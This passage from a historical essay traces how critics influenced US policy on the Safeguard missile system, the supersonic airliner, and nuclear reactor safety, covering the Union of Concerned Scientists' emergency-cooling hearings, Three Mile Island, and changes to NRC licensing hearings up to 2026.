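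Diplomacy explains more of the 1972 treaty than the scientists' campaign does. The American and Soviet governments both wanted to limit an expensive competition, and Nixon treated Safeguard as something to trade in the negotiations. His supporters could argue that the Soviet Union would have conceded less if the Senate had stopped the system in 1969. The critics' influence is easier to see in the choice of sites. A few months after the Army began work outside Boston, the government gave up its plans to put interceptors next to cities.

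The SST was also a poor investment. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found "no economic justification" for it. In 1970 fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against it. Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. But the economic case depended partly on the campaign, because an airliner that had to slow down over land could serve fewer routes and would attract fewer buyers. The weak economy also gave supporters an argument, because the SST promised jobs during an aerospace recession that *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes as deepest on the commercial side.

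Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* divides the opposition into three phases, led first by Lundberg, then by Shurcliff and finally by the Coalition Against the SST, which organised the lobbying in 1970 and 1971. Without these opponents, the airliner might well still have failed commercially, as Concorde did, but after the government had spent much more than the nearly $1 billion it did lose.

Congress voted repeatedly on the SST's funding, which gave the campaign against it time to grow. In 1967 the project's leading opponent in the Senate, William Proxmire, got 19 votes. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Boeing's home state, boasted that he could have had half of those if he had needed them. In 1970 the House approved the money by 176 votes to 172, but in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. An aide to Magnuson said that trading favours works only when an issue is not getting national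 attention. In the final votes of 1971, 216 representatives and 51 senators voted against the project, according to Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed*.

Supporters had to win funding repeatedly, so opponents could stop a project by winning once. Each new request also brought hearings, where officials had to defend the project in public and critics could reply. This worked only because the government was paying. Boeing had financed its 747 privately, so Congress never voted on whether to build it. Congress also had no vote on Concorde's funding. Shurcliff's league supplied about a third of the money for the campaign against Concorde in Britain, but the plane began carrying passengers in 1976.

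## The Union of Concerned Scientists and nuclear reactor safety, 1971 to 1979

Nobody could build or run a nuclear power plant without permission from the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress did not vote on individual plants, because electricity companies paid for them. A 1954 law had given the Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and making it safe. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, used the Commission's hearings to ask whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work.

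### Why large reactors depended on emergency cooling

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. In the usual American design, the uranium sits in thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flows past them to carry the heat away. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, known as decay heat. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. Its decay heat is about 200 megawatts just after shutdown, and an hour later it is still about 40 megawatts, enough to boil away a tonne of water every minute.

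In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the reactor faster than the normal pumps can replace it. The worst case engineers planned for was a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Because the water is under high pressure, most of it would rush out as steam and spray in well under a minute. The emergency system would then have to cover the fuel again quickly. If it failed, the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, would become hot enough to react with steam. That reaction gives off more heat, releases hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the cladding brittle. If the tubes then shattered and the core collapsed into a heap, water could no longer flow between them, and the fuel would melt.

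The Commission had long relied on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity from a melted core. Larger reactors ended that confidence, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). In the late 1960s companies were ordering plants of up to about 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one much above 200. A plant five times as powerful produces five times the decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor, a possibility engineers nicknamed the China syndrome.

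The Commission's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, pressed it to study the problem in 1966. A task force reported the next year that a core meltdown could break through the containment. Safety therefore depended on preventing a meltdown with emergency cooling that engineers had tried only in small experiments. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) reports that the Commission published the task force's report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents.

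The main test was planned for LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho where researchers would deliberately break a cooling pipe. In 1967 they expected to run the test with nuclear fuel in 1971. The contractor managed the work badly, and the Commission changed the design and spent more of its safety budget on breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. By early 1970 the date had slipped to late 1974, while the Commission continued to license plants.

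### The Idaho tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments to prepare for the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). Their electrically heated model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break. The laboratory reported "little or no cooling".

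The model was smaller than a real reactor and had a single loop of pipe to carry water, while power reactors had between two and four. If one loop breaks in a real plant, emergency water may still reach the core through the others. The experiments therefore could not show that a real system would fail, but nobody had predicted their result, which meant the researchers' calculations were unreliable. The Commission had no full-scale test to use instead when it judged real plants.

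Manufacturers claimed that cladding would hold up as long as it stayed below 2,700°F. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that hot tubes could swell by more than 100 per cent, whereas industry experiments had suggested a maximum of 60. Swollen tubes can block the gaps that the water has to flow through.

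The Commission tried to keep the cooling problem secret. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, some regions were short of electricity, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. The Commission did not tell its congressional oversight committee until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page.

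On 19 June, before its task force had finished studying the problem, the Commission announced interim criteria for emergency cooling. Companies had to show by calculation that in a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding would stay below 2,300°F and no more than 1 per cent of it would react with water or steam. They also had to assume, as the Idaho tests suggested, that any emergency water injected during the first rush of escaping coolant would be lost. A few plants would have to reduce their power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at two reactors in Florida. The Union had not yet published anything on emergency cooling, so the laboratories and the press had more influence than it did on this first tightening of the rules.

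### The Union's two reports

The Union's first concerns were the Vietnam War and the arms race. By 1971 it had turned to environmental questions and was opposing a licence for the Pilgrim nuclear plant on the Massachusetts coast. In July it reported that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident and warned of "a peace-time catastrophe". It wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to stop issuing operating licences until the question was settled, and an independent group to assess the plants already running. Network television news covered the report.

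Walker finds that the report added no new information and calls its language alarmist, though he grants that it put the problem in terms journalists could easily grasp. He was the official historian of the agency that took over the Commission's regulatory work, but he had free access to its records and criticizes the Commission just as harshly, saying it "panicked". The evidence supports him about the report, because it relied heavily on the failed Idaho tests, which could not justify the word "likely".

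The Union's second, more technical report, in October, argued that 2,300°F was too high, that the computer programs for predicting an accident were "highly inadequate", and that the criteria assumed the core would keep its shape. Some government scientists privately had similar doubts. William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the Commission that his staff feared cladding could become brittle even below 2,300°F and did not see how the criteria would keep the core in shape. Members of the Commission's task force disagreed about the computer programs.

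Local groups fighting individual plants could now use the Union's work. At one licensing hearing, their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, brought in Daniel Ford, who had co-written the Union's October report, to help him question witnesses. According to a transcript kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Roisman called the report "by far the most sophisticated presentation" on the subject from his side's standpoint.

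The Commission had more than fifty plant applications under review and did not want to repeat the same argument over each, so on 30 November 1971 it announced a single national hearing on the interim criteria. The following month the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II reactor in New York declared that it did not know enough about emergency cooling to grant one. Opponents of other plants could now challenge the criteria too. The critics therefore helped bring about the national hearing, although the Commission held it to keep licensing on schedule.

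### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The hearing opened on 27 January 1972. The Commission's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers and a group of utilities took part, along with about sixty citizens' groups and individuals who had joined to form the Consolidated National Intervenors. The Union supplied the intervenors' technical expertise. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, call the hearing a "watershed event" because the public had never been able to examine how the Commission made its safety policy. Neither Henry Kendall, a particle physicist at MIT, nor Ford, an economist who had graduated from Harvard in 1970, was a reactor engineer.

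The intervenors had no subpoena power and no formal right of discovery, but they could question other parties' witnesses and ask for the documents those witnesses relied on. They made full use of both rights. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) notes that they had more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days to ask questions. By some estimates, the participants received far more than 50,000 pages of documents, including internal memos that the Commission could have withheld, early drafts of the staff's testimony, and comments from consultants who disagreed with parts of that testimony.

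The questioning and the documents made the private doubts public. The staff called twelve witnesses from Oak Ridge and from Aerojet Nuclear, the company that did the safety research in Idaho, and some of them disagreed with the staff's technical views, at least at first. Two members of the regulatory staff who had worked on the problem disagreed with most of the staff's original position. Walker and Wellock write that the hearings led to unflattering front-page headlines and further damaged the Commission's credibility. The Commission could not dismiss its own scientists as amateurs, as it easily could a physicist and an economist.

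The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards refused to send anyone to testify. In a letter to the Commission's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, Siess (1972) explained that the committee gave the public only written advice on which its members had reached a consensus. The committee did answer written questions, and in one answer it conceded that nobody had yet proved some parts of the cooling analysis to be conservative (erring on the side of safety). It still thought that reactors could run without undue risk.

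The intervenors also wanted to ask what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident and how likely one was. The hearing board excluded both subjects because the criteria dealt only with what the cooling system must do once an accident had begun. The intervenors called the board's rulings on scope "prejudicial misconduct". The staff's defence of the rulings was reasonable for a hearing on one rule, but the rulings meant that the longest public examination of reactor safety until then included little about how accidents start.

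Most of the experts did not share the Union's alarm. While the Commission was considering its decision, Ralph Nader and others asked it to shut down twenty reactors or cut their power. The Commission refused, saying that none of the experts the petitioners cited supported such a step. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) and observed that the "vast majority" of witnesses had thought the interim criteria safe enough to go on using. The disagreement the Union had uncovered was about the size of the safety margin, and few of the dissenters thought there was none.

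### What the final rule changed

After 125 days of hearings and more than 22,000 pages of transcript, the Commission adopted a final rule on 28 December 1973. The Federal Register published it a week later. The main differences from the interim criteria were these:

| | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any one point | No numerical limit | 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness |
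| Share of all cladding that may react | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Swelling and bursting of tubes | No explicit requirement | Calculations must include them |

The limit on oxidation matters because how brittle cladding becomes depends on how long it stays hot as well as how hot it gets. A tube that stays at 2,000°F for half an hour can be more brittle than one that briefly reaches 2,300°F, and a temperature limit alone does not account for this. The new oxidation limit and the lower temperature limit both came from the experiments on brittle cladding, and the requirement on swelling addressed Oak Ridge's other concern.

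The changes went in the direction the Union wanted, but the Union was not solely responsible for them. The interim criteria had said that further experiments might lead to a different temperature limit, and the staff first proposed most of the changes in October 1972, though by then it had faced nine months of hearings. Without the intervenors, the Commission would probably have tightened the criteria somewhat later and with much less public explanation. The Commission never agreed to the licensing halt the Union had asked for.

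The hearings also affected research for years. The NRC later wrote that its safety research was focusing mostly on the loss-of-coolant accident, largely because of the hearings and the severity of such an accident. It was one of about 47 kinds of event that could start trouble in a reactor. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) used records of the 1973 hearing to explain the cladding limits in force in 2001.

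### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

Critics had long complained that the Atomic Energy Commission could not be trusted to regulate nuclear power while also promoting it. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its research and promotion work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

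People had suggested splitting the Atomic Energy Commission since soon after the 1954 Atomic Energy Act. The dispute over reactor cooling gave them a vivid example to cite, since the Commission had hidden test results while trying to speed up licences. But the Commission had many other troubles. It had lost the Calvert Cliffs case over its environmental reviews, faced claims that its radiation limits would cause thousands of cancers, and chosen a nuclear waste site in Kansas that proved unsuitable.

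The immediate push to split the Atomic Energy Commission came from supporters of nuclear power. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency that could license nuclear plants faster, and the industry wanted a change for its own reasons. The Union helped discredit the old arrangement, but there is no sign that it changed the lawmakers' plans. Congress might well have split the Commission without the Union's efforts.

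The Union went on to monitor the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Thomas Wellock, who succeeded Walker as the agency's historian, has called the Union "nuclear power's most effective critic". *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (Ford 2022) quotes the phrase. Ford has an interest in this praise because he was the Union's executive director from 1972 to 1979, but a regulator's historian has less reason to flatter the group. In 1976 the Union hired Robert Pollard, an engineer who had resigned from the Commission over safety, and he stayed for almost twenty years.

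In November 1977 the Union petitioned the agency to protect electrical cables better against accidents and fire. Lochbaum (2014), in *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, says that the fire rules of 1981 came about "in large part" because of this petition. Lochbaum, who had taken over Pollard's job, leaves out an obvious second cause. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire lasted more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The agency would probably have written fire rules after that even without the petition. Lochbaum also reports that nearly four dozen reactors had still never met those rules in 2014, and most of the Union's work was trying to get existing rules enforced.

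### The dispute over the Rasmussen study

The cooling hearings had not addressed how likely an accident was. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the probability. His team, which included Commission staff, used fault trees. They began with a failure, such as no emergency water reaching the core, and worked back through every pump, valve or power supply whose breakdown could lead to it. They then combined the probabilities of those breakdowns to estimate the probability of the failure.

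The calculation is only as accurate as its list of causes. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a single event that stops both pumps also occurs once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about eleven times as often. The Browns Ferry fire was such an event, because a fire started by one candle damaged the cables of several safety systems at once.

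Rasmussen's draft came out in August 1974 and the final version in October 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor ran, and found that nuclear accidents were a very small risk compared with fires, dam failures or air crashes. In November 1974 the Union and the Sierra Club answered the draft with a report by Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at an aircraft company. They put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times Rasmussen's figure.

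Gruss's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* records the Union's reasons for criticising the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety study. James MacKenzie, the Union's chairman, said that the aerospace industry had tried the same methods and found them unreliable for estimating accidents. David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the Union's reply, said that people "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise" had written the study. The Union also objected in its reply that the study's uncertainties had "dwindled and vanished" whenever the Commission summarised it for the public.

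The last of these objections held up best. In 1977, after questions from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the panel reported that fault trees were a good method but that the study had greatly understated how uncertain its numbers were. The panel could not tell whether those numbers were too high or too low. It also thought the executive summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the agency withdrew its full endorsement of the summary but did not reject the study as a whole.

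The Union's figure of 400 has proved much less accurate. Applied to core melts, it implies one for every 50 years of reactor operation. American nuclear power plants have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, so they should have had about 80 melts. They have had one, in a large water-cooled reactor at Three Mile Island. The comparison is rough, because the Union was estimating the risk of accidents more broadly and reactors became safer after 1979, but these differences cannot explain so wide a gap. Rasmussen's figure implies 0.2 melts over the same period, or about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. A single accident is too little evidence to show whether he was right.

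### LOFT and Three Mile Island

The LOFT researchers broke a large pipe in a reactor with nuclear fuel in December 1978, seven years later than they had planned, and again at higher power in May 1979. The emergency water reached the core both times. The hottest cladding got to about 960°F in the first test and just under 1,200°F in the second, roughly a thousand degrees below the legal limit. LOFT was about a sixtieth as powerful as a large plant, but it was far more realistic than the nine-inch model. No commercial reactor has had a complete break in a main cooling pipe, so experiments are still the best evidence.

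They count against the Union's claim that emergency cooling was likely to fail. The Union was correct in 1971 in its more modest claim that the Commission was licensing large reactors without knowing whether the cooling would work. The Commission's own staff also wanted more evidence, but was willing to keep licensing without it.

Between the two LOFT tests, a real loss-of-coolant accident happened at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, and water poured out of the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed. But the control room instruments gave no clear picture of what was happening, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut the emergency flow to a trickle. By the time experts understood the problem and flooded the core, about half of it had melted.

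The containment held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer nearby that they could attribute to the accident. But nobody could be sure of this at the time. Hydrogen had collected in the reactor vessel, and Joseph Hendrie, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, worried that it might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to leave, and about 144,000 people left over five days. The agency then worked out that the vessel held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn.

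Both the Union and the regulators had concentrated on whether emergency cooling equipment would work after a large pipe break. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, and the equipment worked until operators switched it off. Rasmussen's study, which the Union had attacked, came closer to predicting this because it found that small leaks and human errors added more to the risk than large breaks did. The hearings may have made matters slightly worse by drawing research towards large breaks, although the Commission had made a large break its standard accident long before the Union became involved.

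More broadly, the accident supported the critics, who had argued for years that nobody could make such a complicated plant foolproof. It also exposed a failure that neither the Union's reports nor the cooling hearings had addressed. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had compiled the information and passed it on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then set up an office to study operating records, tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site and paid for research on small leaks.

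## Licensing hearings, environmental review and public comment as openings for critics

The national hearing on emergency cooling was exceptional. Critics of nuclear plants usually had to use one of four legal procedures: a hearing on one plant's licence, written comments on a proposed rule, an environmental impact statement, or an appeal to the courts. The last three apply to most federal agencies, so opponents of dams, pesticides and railways use them too.

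### The right to a hearing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a permit to build a nuclear plant and later a licence to run it. At either stage, anyone whose interests the plant might affect could demand a hearing. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building a reactor although its own expert advisers had objected in an unpublished report. Congress reacted the next year by making the advisers' reports public and requiring a hearing at both stages, even if nobody asked for one.

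Most witnesses later told Congress that the second hearing was a waste of time when nobody opposed the plant. In 1962 Congress therefore kept the compulsory hearing only for construction permits. It also let the Commission appoint three-person licensing boards, with one member experienced in running hearings and two who were usually technical experts.

To get a hearing on an operating licence, critics must respond to a public notice by a deadline and show that the plant could affect them, usually because they live nearby. They must also file contentions, which are specific objections to the application. The company and the agency's staff can ask the board to reject the contentions. If the board admits at least one, the critics become intervenors and can present evidence for it. The losing side can appeal within the agency and then to a federal appeals court.

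### Thirty-one contentions at Pilgrim

The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) describes how one group went through all these steps. Boston Edison received its permit to build the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts, in August 1968. The Union of Concerned Scientists did not yet exist, so it missed the hearing on whether Plymouth was a suitable place for a reactor. The Commission invited requests for a hearing on the operating licence in April 1971. By then the company had been building for more than two years, and the Commission's staff had spent over a year reviewing its safety report, which initially ran to five volumes.

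The Union and the Sierra Club joined the case together and raised 31 contentions about radiation and safety. They fared as follows:

| Outcome | Contentions |
|---|---|
| Rejected as irrelevant, too general or plainly without merit | 17 |
| Waived | 3 |
| Set aside as challenges to the Commission's rules | 10 |
| Heard on the evidence | 1 |

The ten objections that the board set aside show how hard it was to tell an objection to a plant from an objection to a rule. The interim criteria for emergency cooling set the 2,300°F limit for the fuel tubes and approved certain methods of calculating their temperature. The board could consider a claim that Boston Edison had not followed an approved method, but not a claim that the method was wrong or that tubes might shatter below 2,300°F. The Union said that Pilgrim's tubes would get hotter than the limit, but its only evidence was a problem, not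 specific to Pilgrim, with tests behind General Electric's approved method.

The board had planned to consider referring these ten contentions to the Commission. Shortly before the hearing began, the Commission announced its national proceeding on emergency cooling, and the board told the Union to raise the contentions there.

The hearing at Plymouth, held from 6 to 8 December 1971, dealt with whether the plant could keep hydrogen from reaching an explosive concentration after an accident. The Union offered no evidence and planned to make its case by questioning the other side's witnesses. The board then restricted the questions to the amount of hydrogen that would form if the emergency cooling worked. Much more would form if the cooling failed, but the board had to assume that a system meeting the criteria would not fail.

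Pilgrim got its licence in September 1972, while the Union was still appealing. An appeal board upheld the licence in December. The Union then took ten objections to the federal court, which rejected them all in 1974. The judges reasoned that if critics could hold up every licence until the Commission had finished reconsidering a rule, they could impose a moratorium by themselves. This is a fair point, but Pilgrim held a full-power licence for over a year under criteria that the Commission was replacing with stricter ones. The D.C. Circuit warned that technical disputes like this one "must largely be won or lost at the agency level".

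The Union got nothing it asked for at Pilgrim, but the referral had some value because the national hearing covered the arguments that the board had refused to consider.

### Calvert Cliffs and the environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 let critics raise issues unrelated to radiation, such as the warm water that power plants discharge into rivers and bays. An agency must publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments from other agencies and the public, and respond to them in a final statement before it decides. The law requires the agency to consider the damage but does not forbid it to go ahead.

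The Atomic Energy Commission tried to fit this duty around its existing procedures. It told its licensing boards to weigh environmental effects only if somebody raised them, and to ignore most of them in hearings announced before March 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington struck them down. It held that the boards must weigh environmental costs themselves, even if nobody objected, and that the Commission must review plants it had approved since the Act took effect.

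The Calvert Cliffs ruling slowed licensing across the country. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied applications for 116 reactors filed between 1966 and 1974. An unopposed application from 1966 took about 18 months to produce a construction permit. One from 1971 took about 29 months longer, even after she allowed for the issues that opponents raised. She attributed the delay to the backlog the ruling created, though her sample had only six reactors from 1971.

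At Pilgrim, the ruling led to an extra environmental hearing in June 1972. The Union complained that the impact statement assumed the reactor would always run at full power, although stricter cooling criteria might force it to run at lower power. The court replied that nobody could yet know how much lower. Pilgrim received its licence three months after the hearing. The local group had changed how the Commission reviewed every reactor in the United States, but the plant it was worried about, Calvert Cliffs, still opened in 1975.

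### Vermont Yankee and the limits on judges

Only a rule change can settle many of the questions that licensing boards refuse to hear. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone, and explain its final decision. Commenting costs little because it doesn't require a lawyer, and commenters don't have to live near a reactor. The agency does not have to follow the majority of comments, but a court may strike down the rule as arbitrary if the agency ignores a serious objection.

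The Act does not generally entitle commenters to question the agency's experts, though some judges thought it should, at least when the science was difficult. The Natural Resources Defense Council had objected that the Commission licensed the Vermont Yankee plant without considering the waste from its fuel. The Commission responded with a rule that assigned standard figures to the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, including the waste. It held a hearing on the rule but allowed no discovery or cross-examination. In 1976 Judge David Bazelon, who had ordered the cancellation notices for DDT, wrote the opinion that threw out the part of the rule on waste, because the procedures had not properly tested an official's assurances that disposal would be safe.

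The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in April 1978. It held that, except in extremely rare cases, judges may not make an agency use procedures that no law requires. It reasoned that agencies would otherwise never know in advance what a court would want, and would protect themselves by holding something like a trial over every rule. Judges could still overturn a rule if the evidence did not support it.

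A good argument for Bazelon's approach is that judges who cannot assess the chemistry of nuclear waste can at least make sure that someone who understands it has questioned the agency's witnesses. After 1978, critics could question those witnesses only if Congress or the agency itself gave them the right to do so.

The same judgment reversed a ruling about a plant at Midland, Michigan, where intervenors had argued that the Commission should consider energy conservation as an alternative. The justices said that critics who want an agency to study an alternative must do more than mention it. Volunteer groups therefore had to do more work before an agency would respond to them.

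### Safety or delay?

Steven Ebbin and Raphael Kasper interviewed participants and attended days of hearings for their book *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974). They thought the hearings were a poor way to settle technical disputes, partly because the company and the agency's staff had usually resolved their differences before the public got involved.

In Cohen's sample of construction permit cases, well-funded private groups raised 108 issues. Boards rejected 41 and ruled that another 35 did not belong in the case. Only four, or 4 per cent, led to a major concession, and none of those changed a reactor's safety equipment. One was Calvert Cliffs. In another, intervenors' doubts about the demand for electricity delayed the Nine Mile Point plant in New York by a year. The other two forced companies to install cooling towers.

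The presence of the same groups was associated with a delay of about 12 months, and disputes about severe accidents with a delay of about 18 months, although the boards ruled every such dispute out of order. Each month added a little under 1 per cent to the cost of a plant, so these delays raised it by roughly 10 and 16 per cent. The cost figures are rough because about two-thirds of the reactors were unfinished, and for those Cohen had to use the companies' forecasts. Opponents may also have picked plants with real problems, which would have taken longer anyway.

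The industry took such numbers as confirmation that intervention was expensive obstruction. A company orders major components and signs contracts for skilled labour long before it has a permit, so it pays for every month of waiting. Cohen thought the expense brought some benefit. She found no measurable delay from procedural disputes alone. Delay was associated with particular questions about safety and environmental review, which she took as a sign that the agency was examining them more deeply than it otherwise would have. In several cases she also saw signs that quality control had improved before the public hearing, an influence that a count of victories leaves out.

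A later case at Byron, Illinois, fits her explanation. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to license a nearly finished reactor because the board doubted the quality of the contractors' work. The company did more inspections and got its licence about a year later. But Cohen did not measure whether contested plants were safer, so her study cannot show whether the extra scrutiny was worth a tenth of the price of a reactor.

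Critics complained that they came in too late. By the time of an operating licence hearing, the plant had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a board that sided with the critics would be idling it. Even the construction hearing sometimes came too late, because the Commission let some companies begin work before they had a permit.

Taking part was also expensive. Cohen cites an estimate that full participation in a construction case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in 1974 many groups asked the government for help paying. That year a citizens' group without a lawyer agreed to a faster type of hearing in a case against Duke Power, not realising that it was giving up the right to present any evidence that was not already accepted fact. As a result, it could not use the journal articles it had collected on the effects of radiation.

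### Narrower openings since 2004

The Atomic Energy Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has repeatedly made its hearings less like trials. The biggest change before the current ones came in NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), when the agency was expecting a wave of applications. In most reactor cases, intervenors lost the formal right to discovery and could no longer count on questioning witnesses themselves. Both sides now had to hand over relevant documents without being asked, and the board questioned witnesses, though it could allow cross-examination if it saw a need. The agency wanted to spare everyone the cost of procedures it considered unnecessary for a good record. But questioning witnesses had been the critics' most productive tool in the cooling hearings, and at Pilgrim the Union had planned to rely entirely on it for the one contention it got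 heard.

Environmental review became a weaker opening for critics in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. The federal railway board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the board should have covered the extra drilling and refining the line would cause in more depth. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court. Five of them ruled that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what a statement covers. They also ruled that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that a flaw in the statement is not by itself a reason to cancel an approval.

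Supporters of the decision say opponents had used the 1969 Act to delay projects for years over omissions that would not have changed the outcome. Critics reply that a project's most serious effects may well occur further along the supply chain, as they do with oil. Opponents are now much less likely to win a case by finding a gap in a long environmental review.

The current overhaul of nuclear licensing began with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to complete any hearings on certain reactor applications within two years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, streamline its hearings and rewrite its regulations wholesale. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the order would undermine the agency's independence and endanger safety.

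The mandatory hearing on new reactors changed first. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule in force since May, loosened the procedures. According to the American Public Power Association, it also removed the requirement that the presiding officer make environmental findings, which boards had been required to make after Calvert Cliffs. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that the agency will now hold these hearings early in its review, when it thinks public input is most useful, rather than after the staff has finished.

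A second rule, on hearings that critics request, took effect on 3 December 2026. These hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review as well, but they will now normally start as soon as a board admits a contention. Gayed (2026) gives the details in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, a newsletter for investors. The stage at which the board takes evidence should last about four months, down from nine or more. Oral hearings are no longer the default, and the parties generally need not disclose internal text messages. Critics still have 60 days to request a hearing on the most complex applications, but only 45 or 30 on simpler ones.

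NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the rule "preserves public participation" (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The rule does not change the tests for getting a hearing or the safety standards. The agency expects it to save $67.4 million by 2030, about half of it for applicants. Holding hearings earlier also partly addresses critics' old complaint that they arrive after everything has been decided.

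However, critics may now have to argue before they can read the staff's safety findings. In the cooling hearings they drew on disagreements among government experts, and if a board starts sooner, less of that disagreement may be on record. The rule allows a delay if the staff cannot yet take a position. Short deadlines are also harder on volunteers than on a company's lawyers. Hearings can explain only part of why licensing is slow, since the agency expects requests in 15 proceedings a year and expects about a third of those to reach the evidence stage.

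Public comment had some effect on the NRC's draft rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), which would have made critics present more of their evidence at the outset. After 33 submissions, the agency dropped that requirement and gave boards 10 to 20 more days for several decisions. Gayed thinks it did so to make the rule harder to attack in court, which would mean the comments worked partly because the agency might have been sued.

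Critics do not always get the chance to comment. Late in 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed several of its procedures without asking for comments, as the law allows for procedural rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) that one of the changes, concerning a policy on balancing companies' commercial secrets against the public's right to information, seemed to affect the public interest.

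In July 2026 the NRC proposed new rules for its environmental reviews and a 553-page revision of reactor licensing. In November it announced that its independent expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, would concentrate on safety-significant questions, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support. A narrower role for the committee could leave outside critics with fewer independent reports to cite. Since 1957, those reports have been among the few expert opinions on a reactor that critics could get for free.

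## Lawsuits, disclosed documents and tobacco regulation since 1964

Critics of a nuclear plant could use the licensing procedure, but selling cigarettes required no federal licence. The Surgeon General's committee settled the main scientific question in January 1964. Strong US regulation took decades longer, partly because the first law on the subject also protected the companies.

### The 1965 warning

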